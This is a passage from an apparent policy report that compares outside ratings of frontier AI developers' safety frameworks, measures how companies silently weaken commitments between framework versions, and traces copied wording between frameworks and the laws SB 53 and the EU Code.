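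Two details weaken the 54% best-practice figure. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the leading five developers, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may make promises more readily when it is under less pressure to carry them out. They also disclose that SaferAI, the raters' own organisation, contributed to the process of writing G42's framework, which has the top score on several criteria, including outside audits and a management risk committee (both 90%).

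### Pausing and final decisions

Stelling and colleagues find that most frameworks use discretionary language about pausing. On the criterion that asks for a clear policy to halt development until safeguards are good enough, four companies scored highest, at 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its most severe tier but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker wording for models already deployed. Meta clearly promised to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves even a temporary shutdown to its own judgement. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten the relevant clauses.

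Executives usually make the final decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Anthropic's policy gave the "ultimate determination" to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of the policy. The raters did not treat this as vague in itself. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a defined protocol for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model, and six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 75%.

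The frameworks also leave companies discretion over how much risk is too much. Every company scored below 25% overall on defining its risk tolerance, and most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying what would meet or breach them. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. An outsider reading a typical framework can therefore learn who will decide and by what procedure, but cannot predict the decision.

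A company can also score well for an advisory body that its executives may bypass. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group as an advisory committee, but 50% for the group's ability to push back on management, because the leadership may also make decisions without the group's participation.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks work better as a way for companies to experiment with risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They do not say which purpose a framework should serve, but SB 53 and the Code are based on the assumption that it should let outsiders hold companies to account.

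### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, governance and preparation for extreme risks from future AI. Only four indicators concern frameworks. They match SaferAI's four groups, and the institute also used evidence from SaferAI, but its own panel assigned the grades.

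A panel of seven experts in AI and its governance graded the companies, although not every member graded every domain. The panellists received a sheet of evidence on each company and a general description of each grade. They gave one grade per domain and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. On frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

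Wording affects these grades only through the panellists' impressions. The panellists raise many of the faults that SaferAI scores. They note that thresholds are rarely numerical, and one reviewer criticised all the developers because "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". They call xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", partly because xAI has no defined decision-making authority. The institute also recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The finding that drew press attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

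The grades are nevertheless a poor measure of how specific a text is. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, yet each received a D−, one step below xAI, which has. Z.ai and Alibaba got some credit for signing general safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams.

SaferAI and the panel ranked the five companies they both assessed in broadly the same order, except that SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind and the panel put it one step below. Stelling and colleagues had noticed the same difference from the Index's previous edition. They attribute it to their focus on explicit commitments, because Google DeepMind's text relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", while other raters also counted research output and model reports. The agreement on the rest of the order is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the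 panel used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

### AI Lab Watch and METR's *Common Elements*

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the independent analyst Zach Stein-Perlman, measures what companies do about extreme risks across their whole business. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave each company a percentage in categories such as planning for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about incidents and risks. A framework's wording affects the score only where it bears on what the company does.

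AI Lab Watch's scores for companies' behaviour can differ widely from SaferAI's scores for their commitments on similar subjects. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave OpenAI 32% and Microsoft 0% for sharing risk information. SaferAI gave OpenAI 10% for its commitments to share information with governments and industry, and gave Microsoft 75% for its commitment to disclose risk assessments to the public. The categories do not match exactly, so the figures do not directly conflict.

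METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the same twelve companies' policies without scoring them. It quotes what the companies wrote about nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, and counts how many policies contain each one. All twelve include some form of accountability, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

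METR's counts don't take wording into account. They include xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, although Stelling and colleagues call its commitment to shut a system down heavily hedged. All twelve companies have an accountability element, but the median SaferAI score for governance is 20%. The counts are therefore not evidence that companies have firm commitments. The quotations are more useful for judging vagueness, because METR prints them with page references alongside the matching passages of SB 53 and the Code, and readers can apply Zhu's ladder to them directly.

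*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a rubric with seven criteria and 21 indicators, in which raters grade each criterion from A to F. A regulator or watchdog that wanted something shorter than SaferAI's 65 criteria could start from it.

### Ratings of the documents written for SB 53 and the Code

As of December 2026, no outside rater appears to have published a separate score for a document that its developer designated under SB 53 or the Code. Existing ratings mostly cover voluntary policies or older texts, as the table shows for five developers. Its last column lists the current documents from Zhu's September 2026 manifest.

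| Developer | SaferAI study | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Current document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 and Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework 2 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
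| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 and Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (June 2026) |

Stelling and colleagues knew of Anthropic's compliance framework but scored its voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. That choice is reasonable for a study of risk management, but Anthropic's 34% is therefore not a score for the compliance framework, which is the text that binds the company in California.

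The Index comes closest. Its panel had Anthropic's compliance framework but graded it together with the voluntary policy, so neither document has its own grade, only a shared B−. The panel also read the current documents of Google DeepMind and Meta, so it may have graded their SB 53 frameworks without treating them as such. It did not have OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which appeared six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence, or the version of its framework that xAI had issued five months earlier. The evidence sheets summarise the relevant parts of SB 53 and the Code as context, but the institute does not tell the panel to grade against them.

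AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Two later assessments may cover legally required frameworks. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions an April 2026 UC Berkeley assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta but does not name the documents it covered. Scores from either assessment should not be cited as ratings of a legally required text without checking which document versions were assessed.

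Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) applies a four-level rubric to SB 53 and finds that the statute aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles of AI governance. It does not score any company's framework.

### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI's scores measure whether a commitment is present and how fully the company describes it, not whether the commitment is any good. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that defines a clear capability threshold but sets it too high to catch a dangerous model before release. That company would score well, as would one that promised outside audits and then hired auditors without the necessary expertise.

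The scores also depend on judgement. A detailed but hedged clause could plausibly be scored as either "partially addressed" (25%) or "moderately addressed" (50%). The two reviewers checked scores that a colleague had already given, and the team then discussed them until it agreed. This makes the scores consistent but does not show how often people scoring separately would agree. A difference of one point, like the one between Anthropic and OpenAI or between Meta and Google DeepMind, is best treated as a tie. The gap between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% is too large to be explained by differences in judgement.

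*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a method for scoring countries' AI rules, has people score independently and reports statistics on how far they agree. It also distinguishes between provisions that are absent, provisions that are vague, and provisions that raters cannot score because the evidence is missing. SaferAI's scale separates absence (0%) from a bare mention (10%) but has no "cannot score" option. Such an option matters more for legally required documents, because SB 53 allows redactions and the Code allows a company to publish only a summary. A rater who gave 0% for a detail that the company had sent to the AI Office but not published would be wrongly recording a commitment as absent.

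Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural for a young field. Their ideal risk tolerance would be a statement such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company offers one, and the methods for estimating such a figure may not exist, so a low score on this criterion is weak evidence that a company is being evasive. Low scores on information sharing or outside audits are stronger evidence, because at least one other company has made a firm commitment on each. The scores don't measure legal compliance. The criteria resemble some provisions of the Code, but Stelling and colleagues leave mapping them to the Code for future work.

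Old scores can also be too high or too low for a company's current text. Microsoft scored 90% for describing its governance structure partly because it promised reviews every six months, a promise it has since relaxed. Meta's 2026 text gives refusal rates for the BioTIER biology test and might now score above the 10% ceiling on numerical safeguard targets. Stelling and colleagues rescored xAI and Google DeepMind when those companies changed their texts during the study, but their scores do not cover Anthropic's version 3. Anyone citing a score should also give the document version.

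Finally, scoring a framework's text does not measure the company's conduct. SaferAI's method takes a framework's promises at face value, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices but a sparse framework will score badly. The Index tries to correct for this with news reports and a company survey, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but it has to assume that official statements are true. The panel for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), found a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual safety practices.

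Independent audits could show which kind of error a score contains, but when SaferAI did its scoring, only G42 and Anthropic had made firm commitments to outside reviews of compliance with their frameworks. Anthropic's review would cover only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

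## How to trace weakened wording from one version to the next

A score describes only one version of a framework, and companies keep revising their frameworks. When xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs in the middle of the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues found it hard to tell from outside whether a company had learned something or loosened its commitments, because neither company had explained the individual changes. Zhu's method is to match the commitments in two versions one by one, judge whether each became stronger or weaker, and then check whether the company's own account of the revision would have revealed the change.

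### Getting hold of both texts

A developer can change a framework's text without changing its version number, so two copies with the same number may contain different commitments. Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers and found that nine had been replaced with a different text under the same label or at the same address. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but Meta narrowed the scope of its whole document. It published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and replaced the file in late March without changing the number. The new file still covered models that exceeded the capabilities of the current frontier, but no longer covered those that matched them.

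The AI Safety Watchtower, a public log kept by the nonprofit Midas Project, has tracked unannounced changes to sixteen companies' policy documents since 2024. The log is useful for learning that a document has changed, but Zhu notes that it doesn't measure how much change goes undisclosed or test whether companies hide some kinds of change more than others. Zhu used secondary trackers to find candidate versions, then confirmed each one from the developer's own pages or the Internet Archive.

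It helps to save the company's announcement along with the framework, since the company may edit the announcement later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, now carries the note "Updated April 17, 2026", the day version 3.1 came out. Anyone who wants to know what it said in September 2025 needs an archived copy. The old frameworks are easier to find, since Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists all four versions with their dates.

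Anthropic's compliance framework, which binds it under SB 53, is harder to trace. The July 2026 text includes a changelog for four versions, but the first three were no longer on Anthropic's portal when Zhu looked. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories of systemic risk in March 2026, "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". In June it revised the thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of these entries includes the old wording or shows whether the tiers or thresholds went up or down. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded the March version, so copies of it probably exist outside the company.

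### Matching commitments and judging the change

With both texts in hand, Zhu's procedure runs as follows:

1. List every commitment in the earlier version.
2. For each one, find the passage in the later version that deals with the same kind of duty and the same object. A new section number or new phrasing doesn't break the match.
3. If there is no counterpart, look in the company's other published documents and in any section of mere recommendations. A commitment that survives only there counts as relocated, not removed.
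4. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, its strength on the ladder from "must" to "recommend", how much the company will disclose, or what follows from a result.
5. Classify the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated.
6. Search the later version for commitments that are new, and record them as added.

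A commitment that becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened and is flagged as mixed. This rule increases the number of commitments counted as weakened, so it matters that Zhu also reports the results without the mixed cases.

It can be hard to tell which clause in a new version replaces a clause in the old one, as xAI's revision of August 2025 shows. In February, xAI had committed to have outside red teams test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues compared this with an August sentence saying that xAI "may also provide" outside red teams or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications, and concluded that no commitment to external testing remained. Zhu's codebook treats the August sentence as a separate commitment about disclosure, and matches the red-team promise to a different passage, which weakened it by changing who does the testing.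 The text is weaker on both readings, but they would give different counts, and a critic who quoted the two sentences as "before" and "after" could be told that they concern different things.

### What became of two weakened clauses

The xAI sentence was part of a wider shift. Stelling and colleagues found that the February 2025 draft used "would" for its commitments, while the August version used "may" throughout. The draft said that xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, and the August text said that it "may notify" them. The raters lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, escalation and information sharing as a result.

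In its December 2025 framework, which it declares compliant with SB 53, xAI (2025) kept the August sentence word for word, including its opening hedge, "As necessities dictate". xAI (2026) dropped the sentence in June 2026, along with the entire section on public transparency and third-party review, which removed both the hedge and the promise it weakened. The company still says only that it "may" revoke users' access, shut a system down temporarily and carry out a review afterwards in response to a serious incident. It says it "will" give authorities a copy of an incident report, but only where the law already requires one.

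The June text also dropped xAI's numerical limits. In December, xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The MASK limit was lenient, but anyone with the test results could check whether a system met it. In June, xAI replaced both limits with unspecified "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that incorporate "a margin of security". However, xAI now also commits to a full assessment of systemic risk at least once a year and says it will proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Of the 34 existing commitments that xAI materially changed, Zhu counts 24 as weakened. Although SB 53 requires xAI to justify this revision, Zhu found no published account of it or of any earlier revision by xAI.

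Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to update its safety cases. Under version 2.0, a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". Under version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", as Stelling and colleagues report. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind removed "if deemed necessary", so safety cases now "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring". The removal slightly improves the tone but doesn't strengthen the commitment, because "may" already lets the company decide. Google DeepMind has not restored the firm duty in version 2.0.

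Other details removed in version 3.0 are also still missing. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that would review the company's decisions, but since version 3.0 Google DeepMind has referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 also gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI substantially speeding up AI research. The current text refers to acceleration "from historical rates" and gives no figure.

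### Checking the company's own account

For each material change, Zhu then asks whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account can be a changelog, a marked-up copy, an announcement or a passage in the document itself, but not an employee's personal post. If the reader would learn both, the change is *announced*. If the account identifies the commitment, or a specific group of commitments that includes it, but not the direction or substance of the change, the change is *partly announced*. If the account identifies neither the commitment nor such a group, the change is *silent*. A generic line, such as a reference to refined processes, does not count as identifying either.

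| Revision | What changed | What the company's account reveals | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | A "high" risk model went from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" | States the old and new rule | Announced |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Scheduled reviews went from every six months to at least every twelve | Mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | The threshold for accelerating AI research lost its example of a doubling | Describes the definitions as "sharpened" | Partly announced |
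| OpenAI, beta to 2 | A promise to enable outside research and government access gave way to discretionary third-party evaluation | Nothing in twelve changelog items | Silent |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | A commitment to pause scaling if safeguards fell behind became one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" | Nothing | Silent |

The share of material changes that a company's account fails to identify is the *silent revision rate*. It has two forms, because a partly announced change could reasonably fall on either side. If M is the number of material changes, S the number that are silent and P the number that are partly announced, then:

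- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Google DeepMind's revision from 3.0 to 3.1 shows how the calculation works. Zhu found 27 material changes, of which the company announced 14, partly announced 10 and didn't announce 3. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (3 + 10) / 27, or 48%. The lenient rate is 3 / 27, or 11%. The gap is large because the company often named the part of the document that changed without saying how it changed. One of the six entries in its list is "Included more detail on our risk management process", from which a reader can't tell which duties became firmer or looser.

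Of the 27 changes, ten strengthened an existing commitment, six weakened one and eleven were additions. Google DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and six of the eleven additions, but none of the six weakenings. All six entries on its list describe something it introduced, expanded or reorganised. The revision was still good on balance. It is one of only three in Zhu's study in which most changes to existing commitments did not weaken them, and the outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also concluded that the update improved the framework overall.

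### Results across twelve revisions

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and found 480 material changes. For eight of the pairs, the company gave some account of what had changed. Those accounts did not mention 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) by the strict measure, or 118 (30%) by the lenient one.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
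|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
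| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The other four pairs are all xAI's. Zhu leaves them out of the rate because xAI published no account of any of them. This is defensible, since there is nothing to compare the text with, but it means that xAI, which explained least, does not raise the average. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would bring the strict rate to 71%.

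Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. This share falls to 70% without the mixed changes, and stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer is left out. It excludes the 174 commitments that companies added, most visibly in Meta's 2026 revision, so it does not show that frameworks as a whole bind companies less than before.

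Companies were also less open about loosening a commitment than about tightening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. The pattern held within seven of the eight pairs, although some pairs had only two or four strengthenings, too few to mean much alone. On the lenient measure the gap almost disappears, at 33% against 30%, so companies left out weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings. But when they did mention a change, they more often left out its direction if it was a weakening. Zhu infers no intent from this and points out that changelog writers may simply be keen on the new features.

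Even a long explanation can leave most changes only partly identified or unmentioned. Stelling and colleagues rightly praise Anthropic for publishing its reasons for version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic's account runs to more than 14,000 words, but it fully identifies only 28 of the 86 material changes. It does not mention, for example, that Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A reader would understand the main decision and the reasons for it, but not the rest of the revision. Zhu found somewhat lower strict rates for itemised changelogs (61%) than for narrative announcements (70%), but with only eight pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

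These rates also depend on the unit counted. If a single announced change is enough to mark a whole section of a framework as announced, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The higher rates suit questions about a particular promise, while the lower ones describe how well a company's account covers the document overall.

### Before and after January 2026

Zhu did not find that companies revised more openly once SB 53 was in force. On the strict measure, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions before January 2026, compared with 67% in the five after it. On the lenient measure, the rate rose from 23% to 35%. Across all twelve pairs, the share of weakenings fell from 78% to 72%.

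These figures do not show whether the law made revisions more or less open. The two groups contain only three and five revisions, mostly from different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The later group also includes Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy, which accounts for 86 of that group's 239 changes, although Anthropic designated a different document under SB 53. SB 53 also does not require a list of changes, so a company could comply fully and still have a high silent revision rate.

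### How far to trust the codes

Language models did most of the coding. A model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Zhu later ran the first pass three more times and re-examined the 249 rows on which any of the new runs disagreed. Two more models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, served as second coders on a sample of 50 commitments. Models from one family may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them may overstate how reliable the codes are. Anthropic is also one of the companies whose commitments the models coded.

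Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The two second coders scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's final codes on whether a change was material, and both scored 0.92 on whether a commitment was strengthened, weakened or something else. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, and these figures are uncertain because the sample for that question was just 33 changes.

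The low agreement affected the results. After the re-examination, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because 80 changes moved from silent to partly announced. Google DeepMind's latest revision went from 13 silent changes to 3. The strict rate barely moved, from 67% to 64%, because it treats silent and partly announced changes alike. Anthropic's promise to delete model weights if it could not secure them shows why coders disagree. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3 and announced that it was giving up commitments of that general kind, but did not mention this one. Zhu first coded the removal as partly announced and later as announced.

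The strict rate is therefore the safer figure to cite. The finding that most changes weakened the wording is more reliable than either rate, because coders agreed well on whether a change weakened or strengthened it. Nobody has yet applied the same measure to other regulated documents, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether the change strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu argues that SB 53 requires the wrong disclosure, a justification for the revision. A company can write a sincere and detailed justification without disclosing most of what it changed. The Code of Practice requires a changelog, which is closer to Zhu's proposal, but companies don't have to publish it.

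Under such a duty, Microsoft's entry about adjusting its update cadence would have to read something like "scheduled review, from every six months to at least every twelve (weaker)". Zhu's coders agreed least on whether a general remark amounted to an announcement. The rule would avoid that question, because it is easy to check whether a particular commitment is on a list. The burden also looks modest. Anthropic's version 3, the largest revision in the study, would have needed 86 entries, and the company had already written 14,000 words about it.

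The main difficulty is that "material" is undefined. A company that read it narrowly could publish a short list of changes and claim to have complied. A redline, which marks every insertion and deletion in the new text, avoids that problem because the company doesn't choose which changes to show. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for version 3.0, and Zhu argues that a redline would satisfy the duty mechanically.

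Zhu's own test suggests that a redline alone is not quite enough. The redline of Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes, but readers had to find them among 15 edited passages, six of them purely editorial. For two of the five, Anthropic published no statement of whether the change strengthened or weakened the commitment. A regulator that adopted the proposal would do better to require both a redline and a list of material changes, so that readers could check the list for omissions and the company would have to state which commitments it had weakened.

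## How to tell copied text from shared legal language

Comparing different companies' frameworks shows which passages a company probably did not write itself. In June 2026, for example, xAI published a framework containing 53 consecutive words about accepting risk that also appear in the framework OpenAI had published a month earlier. Shared wording can be boilerplate, but it can also come from a law that applies to both companies. A reader therefore has to identify and exclude text from common sources before treating the remaining overlap as evidence of copying.

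### Where shared wording comes from

One common source of shared language is SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Its most recognisable phrases, in the text archived by AGORA, are "arising from a single incident" and the list of crimes "murder, assault, extortion, or theft". Another source is an appendix to the Code of Practice that describes each of the Code's four named risks in two or three sentences. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces this appendix.

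METR's public-domain example framework largely repeats the other two sources. An early version, *Safety and Security Framework*, followed the third draft of the Code and was published in English, French and Chinese. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) follows the final Code. Its update of 18 November 2025 added SB 53 and a key that marks each passage as derived from the Code or the AI Act, from SB 53, or from neither. Passages in the last group contain METR's own example methods and general best practices. If a company's text matches these passages, that would point to METR as the source, since text matching the others could come directly from the Code or the laws themselves.

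METR repeats the Code's descriptions of weapons risks and loss of control word for word, so nobody could tell from those passages which text a company had used. But METR's cyber description leaves out the Code's closing list of examples, which includes "exploit generation" and "attack scaling". OpenAI's definition has the list, so OpenAI evidently worked from the Code for that definition.

Laws can also borrow from company frameworks. Anthropic writes in its post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the principles behind companies' voluntary standards helped inform SB 53 and the Code. Companies have borrowed from one another too. A footnote in Google DeepMind's framework lists documents that informed it, including Anthropic's policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and METR's collection of company policies. A phrase that appears in both a law and a framework may therefore have started in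 a framework.

### The steps

1. Save a dated copy of each framework, since the dates help to show who could have borrowed from whom.
2. Put passages on the same subject side by side. METR's *Common Elements* already groups excerpts from twelve policies by topic, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets five companies' frameworks beside the Code's measures.
3. Mark every run of four or more consecutive words that also appears in a common legal source.
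4. Remove those words and compare what is left with the other companies' texts.
5. Read the passages again for what a company altered or left out, and for what it added after the shared wording.

Extracting the text is sometimes the hardest part of comparing frameworks. Anthropic released its compliance framework in December 2025 through an online viewer that made it hard to download the document or copy its text.

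The four-word minimum comes from *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017), an accounting study of the annual reports that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The study counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that also appeared in most companies' reports. That test needs thousands of documents, so with only twelve frameworks it makes more sense to compare each text with known sources.

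They also found that the reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. New disclosure requirements explained most of the added length, nearly all of which was in the sections on fair value, internal controls and risk factors. SB 53 could have a similar effect on frameworks, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured a trend.

### A worked example: how three companies define their risks

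The risk definitions in three current frameworks illustrate the method, but they are a few short passages per company, which is far too little text to rate a whole document.

A word counts as shared if it belongs to a run of at least four words that also appears in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk or in the Code's descriptions of the four named risks. British and American spellings count as the same, hyphenated words count as one, and abbreviations in brackets do not count. The overlap is then:

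overlap = shared words / all words in the company's definition

| Risk | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 40 of 45 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 25 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 39 of 44 | 7 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Harmful manipulation | 6 of 33 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Loss of control | 21 of 43 | No comparable definition | 15 of 15 |
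| Total | 106 of 165 (64%) | 7 of 52 (13%) | 22 of 78 (28%) |

OpenAI took its cyber and weapons definitions almost entirely from the Code but changed a few words. After a general description, the Code continues, "This includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". OpenAI replaced "This includes" with "such as by". Under Zhu's rule for lists, that change turns guaranteed items into examples. The effect is probably small because the general description is broad enough to cover those items anyway, but a reader who looked only at the 89% match would miss the change.

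OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the inability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" from the Code with the list of crimes from SB 53, which makes sense for a document that has to satisfy both. Its definition of manipulation is mostly its own. It keeps the Code's "strategic distortion of human behaviour" but drops "or beliefs" and the reference to "high-stakes decision-makers", and adds influence operations and election interference. An attempt to manipulate one senior official clearly fits the Code's description, but a reader would have to infer that OpenAI's covers it.

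Rewording the legal text can also narrow a definition. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, whereas OpenAI's general definition of systemic risk lists "greater than 50 fatalities" and omits injuries. The statutory meaning still applies, because OpenAI introduces the figure with "including" and says elsewhere that its framework covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. Even so, copying the statute's wording would have been better here.

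Google DeepMind's definitions share almost no wording with the legal texts. The only match, seven words ending in "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear", is probably a coincidence, since that is the usual name for this group of weapons. Counting only matches of eight or more words would exclude it, but would also exclude the list of crimes that OpenAI took from SB 53. No minimum length separates copying from coincidence in every case, so anyone publishing such counts should state the minimum they used and check the short matches by hand.

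Low overlap doesn't make a definition more specific. Google DeepMind describes cyber risk in 14 words, as models helping with the "development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack". The Code's longer description is more informative because it explains how a model could make attacks worse.

### What is left after removing the legal text

xAI's definition of loss of control comes word for word from the Code or from one of its copies. Without the words it shares with the two laws, 56 words remain in its definitions, and 38 of those also appear in Google DeepMind's. The two companies define weapons risks and harmful manipulation identically. In a footnote, xAI credits the Code for its terminology on manipulation. The term does come from the Code, but the definition has Google DeepMind's wording.

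The dates suggest that xAI borrowed from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework already contained the weapons definition. In December, xAI still described only two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and it adopted the four-part scheme later. The dates cannot rule out that both companies used a third text, such as a lawyer's template or an industry draft.

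Small oddities can be better evidence of copying than long matches. Google DeepMind and xAI both describe their "current understanding and approach of how" severe risks may be anticipated, an awkward phrase that two writers are unlikely to have written independently. Spelling can also suggest where text came from. xAI uses the British "modelling" and "analysing" where it describes how it identifies and models systemic risk, as the Code does, but the American "analyzing" in a passage it shares with OpenAI. OpenAI's framework also mixes the two, using "systemic risk modelling", the Code's term, in one paragraph and "threat modeling" in the next.

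The overlap between xAI and OpenAI matters more, because it lies in the sections on how the companies decide and who is responsible. Here are three passages from xAI's framework beside OpenAI's:

- *Accepting risk.* In the 53 identical words, each company says how it weighs remaining risk and that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework sets out tiers for three categories. xAI's contains no risk tiers at all, so a reader cannot tell what xAI reviews. It may have tiers in documents it has not published.
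- *Checking test results.* The next 26 identical words concern extra evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold, "such as human expert red-teaming". OpenAI's sentence goes on to expert consultations and third-party evaluations. xAI's stops at red-teaming.
- *Governance.* xAI's governance section is 54 words long, and 48 of them appear in OpenAI's. OpenAI then identifies the company responsible for compliance in California and the one responsible in the EU, and gives the Irish company's board oversight of systemic risk. xAI adds nothing in that section, although it mentions designated "risk owners" in the one on incidents.

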